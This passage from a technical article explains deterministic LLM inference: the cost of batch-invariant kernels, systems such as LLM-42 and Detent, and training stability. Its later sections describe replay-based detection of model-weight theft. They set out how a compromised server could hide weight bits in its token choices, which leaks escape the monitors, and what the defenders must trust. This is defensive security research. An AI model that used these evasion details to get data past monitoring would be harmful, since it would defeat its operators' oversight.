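Thinking Machines measured the total slowdown from deterministic serving by sending 1,000 requests, with answers of about 100 tokens each, to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, which is 61.5% longer than standard vLLM. Throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, fell by 38%. Hatta misreports the 61.5% as a "throughput cost", which would mean that the requests took about 68 seconds. Hatta also attributes the 1,000 identical answers to Qwen3-8B, but they came from the much larger Qwen3-235B.

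The slowdown depends heavily on the test. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) timed the same matrix kernel on a calculation from Llama 3.1 8B. It peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below the 527 trillion of NVIDIA's library. They attribute the gap to the kernel never splitting sums and not using newer GPU features. *CoRun* reports that batch-invariant kernels reduced a server's total throughput by up to 74%.

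### Checking the fast answer afterwards

LLM-42 relies on most tokens coming out the same in any batch. The server writes an answer with its ordinary kernels but doesn't show it to the user yet. After a set number of tokens, it runs those tokens through the model again to verify them. In most GPU kernels, the order of addition depends on the shape of the input, so the verification run always processes the same number of tokens, adding dummy tokens if the answer ends early. Its result therefore doesn't depend on other requests.

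Suppose the server has confirmed an answer up to "1918," and the fast kernels continue with "in", "New" and "York". The verification run also produces "in", but then "Queens". The server keeps "in", discards "New" and "York", takes "Queens" from the verification run and continues from there. If all three tokens had matched, it would have kept them and gained a fourth from the verification run. Every check adds at least one confirmed token, so the server can't get stuck.

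The server also replaces the KV cache entries with those from the verification run. Two runs can produce the same token while their cached values differ in the last digits, and that difference could change a later token.

Gond and colleagues compared LLM-42 with SGLang's deterministic mode, which applies to the whole batch. With 11 simultaneous requests, standard SGLang generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, and the total fell to about 415. LLM-42 verified only that one request and reached 911.

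Checking a longer stretch of output at once takes less compute per token, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The server regenerated 46% of its output when it checked 256 tokens per request, compared with 7% at 32 tokens. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. With this grouping, the server recomputed 0.3% of tokens on ordinary chats and 11% on long scientific documents when every request was deterministic.

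The prototype briefly pauses all requests during verification. It also cannot reuse stored computation from earlier turns of a conversation, which is a serious drawback for chatbots and agents because they resend the growing conversation at each turn.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Two other systems control the batches and leave the kernels unchanged. CoRun processes each prompt by itself and pads batches to a fixed size while it generates the answers, so the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and shape of the batch.

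*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, noting that batch-invariant kernels are not enough if the server still chooses among them according to the batch, because two such kernels can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent analyses the code that chooses the kernel and finds the few values through which the batch can influence the choice. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, fixing three values is enough to remove that influence. Detent then searches for the fastest permitted settings for the expected traffic and keeps them unchanged while the server runs.

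In tests on four GPUs, Detent needed 4 to 17% more time per token than standard software. The deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as standard software, though the most extreme gaps arose on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. The researchers also tested one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 12 to 18 requests per second:

| Method | Median time per request (standard software = 1) |
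|---|---|
| Detent, all requests deterministic | 1.04–1.05 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.39–1.49 |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests deterministic | about 1.2–1.26 |
| LLM-42, all requests deterministic | about 4.1–5.4 |

The LLM-42 rows combine two of the ratios that Xin and colleagues report. Gond and colleagues measured an increase of only 3% with 2% of requests deterministic, but they used an older version of SGLang and a different model of H100. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version, in which SGLang's own deterministic mode was also 1.76 times as fast. Their comparison naturally favours their own system, but they checked their adaptation against the official code and found almost the same speeds. In batch processing of long documents, LLM-42 remained up to 2.6% ahead of Detent when at most a fifth of requests were deterministic.

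Detent's weakness is that its settings suit only one kind of traffic. Serving long documents with settings tuned for short chats made one test take 4.17 times as long.

### Training a model to have fewer near-ties

All of these methods change the server. In November 2026, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reported an attempt to change the model instead. Rounding changes a token only when the two highest logits, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are very close, so they fine-tuned models with an extra penalty for small gaps:

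$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (z_1 - z_2)\bigr).$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (they used 1), and $m$ is the gap they wanted between the two highest scores. They set $m$ to twice the size of the rounding changes they had measured, because rounding could lower the leading score and raise the runner-up at the same time. In their main test $m$ was 1.5, so a gap of 0.2 adds 1.3 to the loss and a gap of 2 adds nothing.

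They trained a model with half a billion weights on school mathematics problems and compared it with a copy trained the same way but without the penalty. Both models answered test questions one at a time and in batches of 32.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that changed with the batch | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that diverged | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |

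The penalty reduced changed tokens by 35%. Smaller values of $m$ had less effect and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 points. The typical gap at which a token still changed was 0.125 with or without the penalty, so the remaining changes were no harder to trigger. The improvement also didn't carry over to programming problems. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that the method "does not, and cannot, deliver determinism". Almost three points of accuracy is a lot to lose when more than a third of the answers still vary, and nobody has tried the method on a large model.

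### What vLLM, SGLang and commercial hosts offer

People who run open-weight models can now turn determinism on. In an older version of vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the developers ruled it out for live servers because they considered it almost impossible to control which requests arrive together. The current version tells users of live servers to enable batch invariance, a mode that is off by default and still in beta. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode supports certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on models such as DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Kimi models aren't on the tested list, though untested models may also work.

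SGLang has had a deterministic mode since September 2025. LMSYS's announcement, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reported an average slowdown of 34% for two types of attention kernel and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. The mode supported only dense models at first, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now also covers the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

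Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested vLLM and SGLang by comparing all the logits bit by bit, which is stricter than comparing texts. They varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, and whether it reused stored results. They also compared the logits from writing an answer with those from reading the same answer back. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons, while standard vLLM matched in 282. SGLang's corresponding mode also matched in all 784 with one attention kernel, but with another it gave the same logits for writing and reading in only 3 of 384 cases.

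On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons in every category. The best result was 447 matches out of 784, from vLLM. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug, but users can't assume that the mode works on an untested model. Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching can't change the logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but ran slower than the standard programs and SGLang's deterministic mode.

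Customers of the best-known closed models can't switch on anything similar. According to *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, no major commercial provider had put batch-invariant kernels into its general service by June.

Some smaller companies, such as Scaleway and EigenCloud, do offer repeatable answers. EigenCloud sells determinism as the main feature of its EigenAI service. SiliconANGLE (2025) described EigenAI as a service for open models, including gpt-oss-120B, aimed at uses such as trading and contract negotiation. EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* says that the company fixes the weights and the quantization and uses only H100 GPUs, and it labels the service an alpha version. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* puts the overhead at under 2%, less than Detent's in the test above.

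### What exactly the guarantee covers

A deterministic server guarantees that the same prompt, with the same seed and sampling settings, gives the same bits whatever other requests the server is handling. The guarantee holds only while the weights, the software and its settings, and the type and number of GPUs also stay the same. Under Qin and colleagues' formal definition, if two requests share a configuration, a prompt and the initial state of the random generator, their logits and tokens must agree bit for bit at every position that both answers reach. If the server cuts one answer short, the shorter answer must match the beginning of the longer one. The definition doesn't require the server to finish an answer, or even to start one.

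The guarantee therefore ends when the GPU generation changes. vLLM guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. A laboratory that replaces its H100s with newer chips can make the new machines deterministic too, but their answers may differ from the H100s' answers. Changing software settings can also change the answers. Xin and colleagues got different text for some problems when they adjusted Detent's settings for heavier traffic, so an operator who retunes the server should record the change as carefully as a new model version.

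When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a sum, and the order in which the GPUs combine these parts can also affect the result. LMSYS reported that two GPUs gave deterministic results without special measures, since two numbers have the same total in either order. With more GPUs, the software has to fix the order, which vLLM's mode now does for all the models on its list.

Changing the number of GPUs causes a separate problem because it regroups the partial sums. A server with two GPUs may always return one result, while a server with four always returns another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this by using the same pattern of additions for any number of GPUs.

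Fixing the order isn't always enough. Some servers store intermediate results in an 8-bit format and choose its scale from the largest values in the whole batch, so one customer's request can change how coarsely the server rounds another's. According to Xin and colleagues, batch-invariant serving in this format needs a scale that is either fixed in advance or set separately for each token.

### Making the sampler and the trainer agree

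Determinism has been most useful in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model on its own graded answers. The sampler program has the model write answers to practice problems. The trainer program then recomputes the probability of every token in those answers and adjusts the model's weights to make the good answers more likely. The two programs usually run different kernels, so their probabilities differ slightly. In a test by Xin and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens had exactly the same probability in both programs, depending on the training step.

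The trainer then learns from answers that came, in effect, from a slightly different model. Developers often correct for this with importance weighting, which weights each answer by the ratio of the trainer's probability for it to the sampler's. If the two probabilities are exactly equal, no correction is needed.

Thinking Machines tried all three possibilities on a set of mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without any correction, the reward, a measure of answer quality, collapsed partway through training, and the KL divergence between the two programs jumped at about the same time. Training went smoothly with both importance weighting and bitwise identical probabilities. The divergence stayed around 0.001 with importance weighting and was exactly zero throughout with identical probabilities.

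vLLM's later *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* gives further support. The developers matched vLLM with the training program TorchTitan on a model with 1.7 billion weights. The model reached a higher reward in fewer steps than with mismatched kernels, but the run was 2.4 times slower, which cancelled much of the benefit.

Xin and colleagues reduced the overhead of the match. They tested a training recipe that earlier researchers had found to collapse in BF16. With standard software, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500, and the model's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the reward reached 0.843, and training took 1.18 times as long per token. Because they chose a recipe known to fail, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training runs collapse. The earlier researchers had reduced the mismatch just by switching to FP16.

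Exact repetition also helps developers compare training methods. LMSYS reported two reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-8B with identical learning curves. This required a deterministic sampler and a deterministic trainer, including an attention kernel that always adds numbers in the same order during the backward pass. A developer who changes one setting and sees a different curve can then be sure that the setting caused it, rather than server load.

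### Whether one fixed answer hides too much

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that always returning the same answer hides how uncertain a model is and which other lines of reasoning it might have followed. Some techniques depend on varied answers, such as having a model solve a problem many times and taking the most common result. According to the paper, their accuracy drops sharply when every attempt has to be the same.

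The concern is most serious for safety tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request 1% of the time. A single greedy answer will probably be harmless, and a deterministic server will return the same harmless text every time the request is repeated. With 300 independent samples, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The paper found that dangerous answers appeared only when testers took many samples and varied the prompts. It also warns that a deterministic server lets an attacker reliably repeat a successful exploit.

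However, most of this is an objection to testing with only one answer, which deterministic arithmetic doesn't require. A tester can set the temperature to 1 and send the same prompt 300 times with seeds 1 to 300. The answers will vary according to the model's probabilities, and the tester can reproduce any of them from its seed. If answer 217 explains how to make a weapon, the developer can regenerate it, examine the model's calculations and use it to test a fix. The same method works for generating many solutions to a problem and taking the most common one.

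Leaving the server nondeterministic is a poor way to get varied answers. Even on such a server, greedy decoding would usually not produce a dangerous answer with a 1% probability unless it was nearly tied with the most probable answer.

SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 when a request doesn't specify one, so a tester who requests 300 answers to a prompt without setting seeds gets the same answer 300 times. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers still changed in all 20 of their test cases where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The answers repeated when every request sampled with temperature alone. Detent avoids the problem by accepting only requests that sample with temperature alone when it runs in seeded mode.

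### When the repeated answer is wrong

As Qin and colleagues note, a deterministic system can still produce something other than what the model should. For example, a server that gave "sunny" the highest score after every prompt would satisfy their definition of determinism.

Xin and colleagues tested both whether answers stayed the same and whether they were correct. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 1,319 school mathematics problems in SGLang under light traffic, heavier traffic and overload. With standard software, the wording of 790 answers changed with the load, and 33 of those also changed in their final result. Between 1,236 and 1,240 answers were correct, depending on the load. In SGLang's deterministic mode, no answer changed by a single token, so the same 1,235 were correct and the same 84 wrong at every load.

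With a deterministic server, you can't use agreement between repeated runs to judge the model's confidence, because ten identical answers carry no more information than one. If a standard server gives the same greedy answer ten times, the model probably had few near-ties between candidate tokens.

The guarantee also applies only to an identical prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that models that looked perfectly reliable on standard wordings often failed when someone rephrased or reordered the same request. A company that tests a deterministic assistant on 100 questions knows how it will answer those 100, as long as the assistant's tools and stored data stay the same. But a customer who words one of them differently may get a different answer, which the assistant will also repeat every time it receives that wording.

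## Replaying answers to detect stolen weights

Repeatable answers can also help a company protect its weights. An egress limit slows a thief, but the company still has to send answers to its customers, and an intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weight file in those answers. In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed a defense based on replay, which means recomputing recorded answers on a second machine. When the seed is known, the next token from an uncompromised server can hardly vary. If a recorded token falls outside that small variation, something is wrong with the server.

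### How the replay works

The inference server runs the model, and the company assumes that an intruder may control it. A separate API server passes prompts and answers between the inference server and the customers. It logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the code. A third machine, the verification server, has a trusted copy of the model and checks random answers from the log.

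The verification server feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together. One pass gives the logits for every position, each calculated from the recorded text before it. The server then repeats the random draw at each position with the logged seed and compares the result with the recorded token. One mismatch doesn't affect the checks that follow. If the server generated the answer again, rounding would sooner or later produce a different token, and the two texts would then diverge, as the Feynman answers did. Processing a finished text is also 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the GPU can process all positions at once.

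The check has to consider which token replaced the expected one, as well as how many tokens differ. More than 98% of tokens matched in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, so a simple rule would be to accept up to 2% mismatches. Under that rule, a thief who could put any token in those places, each carrying about 16 bits, would control 2% of the traffic. If the company sends out 1,000 GB a day, that is 20 GB, enough to copy a 1 TB model in 50 days.

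### Checking one token

If the inference server draws its tokens with the Gumbel-max method, the verification server can use the seed to recreate the noise exactly. It then measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the winner's:

$$\delta = (z_{\text{winner}} + T\,G_{\text{winner}}) - (z_{\text{recorded}} + T\,G_{\text{recorded}}).$$

In the weather example from the first section, the totals at $T = 1$ were 2.50 for "cold", 1.81 for "sunny" and 0.37 for "strange". If the log contains "cold", the gap is zero and the token passes. If it contains "sunny", the gap is 0.69, and the token passes only if rounding could have caused it.

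Suppose that tests on honest servers show that rounding shifts such gaps by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$. One of the scores that Karvonen and colleagues describe then gives the probability that rounding alone put the recorded token ahead:

$$P = \Phi(-\delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. For a gap of 0.69, this is about three in a trillion, so the check flags "sunny".

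If the random draw for "sunny" had been 0.53 instead of 0.30, its noise would be 0.45 and its total 2.45, only 0.05 below that of "cold". Rounding would then put "sunny" ahead about 30% of the time, so the check has to accept either word.

Rinberg and colleagues used a more elaborate score that works on the same principle. It was imperfectly calibrated and gave about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B the worst possible rating, so they added a second test based on the token's rank among the raw logits, before any noise. Honest tokens nearly always rank near the top. The researchers classify a token as suspicious if it fails only the first test and as dangerous if it fails both.

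### Why noise sets the limit

If the check accepts several tokens at a position, a dishonest server can choose among them, and that choice can carry information. With $|A_t|$ acceptable tokens at position $t$, an answer can leak at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}.$$

In the first weather case, only "cold" is acceptable, so the position can carry zero bits ($\log_2 1 = 0$). In the second, "cold" and "sunny" are both acceptable, so the position can carry one bit. If 8% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the average capacity is 0.08 bits per token.

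The number of acceptable tokens depends on the noise. If the check accepts any token with a probability of at least 1%, then with $\sigma = 0.1$ it accepts gaps of up to 0.23. If the servers were ten times more consistent, the limit would be 0.023, and the check would reject "sunny" in the second case too. With no numerical differences, only one token would be acceptable, and the thief could not hide data in the choice of tokens.

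This gives a company a security reason to use deterministic serving, but the verification server has to match the serving machines. Karvonen and colleagues replayed honest answers from Qwen3-30B on an H200 GPU. The largest 0.1% of gaps started at 0.01 when the same type of GPU had generated the answers, and at 4.02 when an A100 had. A company that serves customers on several types of chip has to tolerate the differences between them or keep a matching verification server for each type.

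### The test on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, running on vLLM. They counted how many tokens the check would have accepted at each position of honest answers, rather than simulating a thief. These counts give an upper limit on how much a thief could leak undetected.

For Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models, the ceiling on leaked data was below 0.5% of the traffic, or about one bit for every 12 tokens. At that limit, a company that sends out 1,000 GB of text a day would leak at most 5 GB, so copying a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

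The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as less than $10^{-2}$ (1%) in the abstract but as $10^{-2}$% (0.01%) in the introduction. The intended figure is probably 0.01%, because the curves showing the results plot the rate in percent, though there is no table to confirm it. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, compared with more than 99% at 1%.

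The 200-fold slowdown overstates the improvement for most companies because it compares the check with no defense at all. Without any defense, a thief could fill every answer with raw data, but a simple filter for improbable text would catch such gibberish. On the other hand, the ceiling assumes the best case for the thief, in which the outside recipient knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities, and the thief uses every choice the check leaves open.

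Two other factors favour the thief. The researchers measured the ceiling on ordinary prompts and did not determine how much higher it would be on prompts chosen by a thief. The thief could also compress the weights before sending them out. If the company stores the model at 4 bits per weight, compressing it to half a bit would cut the 200 days to 25, though the stolen model would be worse.

### When to raise an alarm

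One suspicious token proves little, so the company must decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues left that decision to each company because nobody knows in advance whether a thief would use one account or thousands.

The follow-up *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr turned the 2025 rule into a hard alarm that went off at the first dangerous token, and tested it on streams of 250 answers. (Warr works at Anthropic and was also part of the 2025 team.) The alarm went off in nearly all the honest streams, but never when the server leaked data without using the seed. The leaked tokens failed the first test but not the rank test, so they only counted as suspicious. But honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token, and a rounding difference at that point makes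 the token fail both tests.

Their own method collects evidence over many answers. For each answer, it records whether any mismatch had a gap above a certain size. Honest answers contain such a mismatch at some rate $q$, which the researchers estimate cautiously from 125 honest answers. A running score starts at 1, and after each answer the method multiplies it by

$$E = 1 + \lambda\,(A - q),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The method chooses $\lambda$, the strength of the update, from earlier answers only.

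Suppose $q$ is 5% and $\lambda$ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.75, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.75. For honest traffic the average factor is $0.05 \times 5.75 + 0.95 \times 0.75 = 1$, so the score does not rise on average. If a leak raises the share of answers with a mismatch to 20%, the score grows by about 13% per answer in the long run and passes 200 after about 45 answers.

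The method keeps one score for each of seven gap sizes and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic triggers an alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in the estimate of $q$ raises this limit to 1%.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Leak without the seed: median answers until alarm | Leak with the seed: streams detected at the highest rate tested |
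|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 100% (0.036 bits per token) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 100% (0.047 bits per token) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 1.7% (0.046 bits per token) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0% (0.030 bits per token) |

The monitor raised no alarm on any honest stream and caught every leak that didn't use the seed. When the server did use the seed, the result depended on the model. The monitor caught every leak from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token and none from Qwen3-30B at 0.030. The two models it performed poorly on are both mixture-of-experts models. Their honest answers mismatch more often, including at large gaps, so a leak stands out less. Rounding may change which experts process a token, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say four models are too few to establish the cause.

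The undetected leak from Qwen3-30B is within the 2025 ceiling of about 0.08 bits per token. At two bytes per token, 1,000 GB of text a day is 500 billion tokens. A leak of 0.030 bits per token would remove 1.9 GB a day, so stealing a 1 TB model would take about 17 months. Small secrets are much harder to protect, since the 100 MB adapter from Rinberg's egress example would leak in little more than an hour.

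The streams were also short. Stealing 1 TB at this rate would take about 260 trillion tokens, which would give a monitor far more evidence than 250 answers do. The extra evidence helps only if the leak raises the mismatch rate above the honest level. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the model, the software and the mix of customers' questions stay as they were when the company measured $q$.

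### What the company has to trust

Replay moves the security problem from the inference server to a few simpler machines. The verification server must run the correct code, but it doesn't have to be fast, so the company can use plain code that is easy to inspect. A separate team can run the server. It needs to send out only a verdict on each answer, so its egress limit can be very low.

The log must also be complete and accurate. If an intruder could send one text to the customer and log another, the logged text would pass the replay check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each record, signed with a key that only the logging device has, which would expose later changes. Every outgoing message must also correspond to an incoming request.

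The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the company will check. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. Even the larger sample is a tiny fraction of a large service's traffic. But the company must also recognise the answers that contain hidden data, and the 2026 results show that this can be harder than sampling them.

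Finally, the seeds must come from a source that the intruder can't influence, since whoever chooses the seed can steer the text without causing a mismatch. The paper's main description of the threat lets outside users choose seeds, but its detailed list of assumptions rules this out. Ruling it out is safer and fits the advice that providers should not let customers set seeds.

Even if all of this holds, replay checks only whether the model wrote the recorded text. It does not detect someone who carries out a disk, copies a backup or sends signals through the timing of messages. It also does not detect distillation, because collecting the model's unaltered answers causes no mismatches.

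The verification server must also reproduce the sampling program exactly. Ollama, for example, can skip the random draw when top-p leaves only one candidate. If the server makes that draw anyway, its later draws will not match Ollama's. Many providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Rinberg and colleagues describe how to extend the check to speculative decoding but did not test it. They also did not test very large models such as Kimi K3, which has about 90 times as many weights as Qwen3-30B.

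No AI company appears to have announced that it replays customer traffic to look for stolen weights. The 2025 paper thanks one person for insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings", but doesn't name a company.

### Finding a downgraded model

Companies may adopt replay because it also finds mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. A replay would have shown large gaps immediately.

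Their method, Token-DiFR, averages the gaps over many tokens. They altered Qwen3-30B in several ways and measured how well the average separated the altered model from honest ones. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered model has a larger average gap than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Weights at 4 bits | KV cache at 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
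|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A reply of 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, is enough to detect 4-bit rounding. A company that wants fewer than 1% false alarms needs closer to 1,000 tokens. The method needs many tokens because even an altered model usually picks the same token as the original, and matching tokens don't help tell the two apart. The small change in temperature was hard to detect here because the honest answers came from different types of GPU. When the verification server matched the serving machine, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

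Replaying an answer requires the weights, so customers of closed models can't use this method. Customers of open-weight models can, most easily at temperature zero, where they don't need a seed. However, a dishonest host could run the correct model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest. To check ordinary sampled answers, customers need a host that accepts their seeds and discloses its sampling code.

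### Fingerprints, statistics and proofs

Comparing activation fingerprints is much more sensitive than comparing tokens. The provider saves a compressed version of the model's internal numbers as the model generates text, and the checker compares it with its own. In Activation-DiFR, the version by Karvonen and colleagues, both sides multiply each token's list of several thousand numbers by the same random matrix, which shortens the list to between 1 and 64 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between lists. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, because the internal numbers differ even where the chosen token is the same.

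Fingerprints are a poor defense against theft, though. They show that the right model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. A compromised server could write any text, run the model over it and produce a valid fingerprint.

Statistical tests compare a provider's answers with the typical answers of a reference model, as Parikh's single-word questions do. They don't need the seed or the provider's cooperation. But a model can give many different answers that all look typical, so a thief has far more room to hide data in them than under a replay. An altered model can also be adjusted to pass. Karvonen and colleagues changed the temperature of a 4-bit model until its tokens were, on average, as probable as the original's. A test based on that average then did hardly better than chance at detecting the change, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

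Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a calculation correctly without the checker repeating it or seeing the weights. If the proof also covered the random draw, the check would not have to allow for noise. But these proofs are slow to produce. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another would need about 41 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion.

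Cryptographers are still working on the problem. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a modular system of short proofs for language models. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for people whose devices, such as phones, are too small to run a large open-weight model. They can have an outside server do the calculation while keeping their question private, and still check the result.
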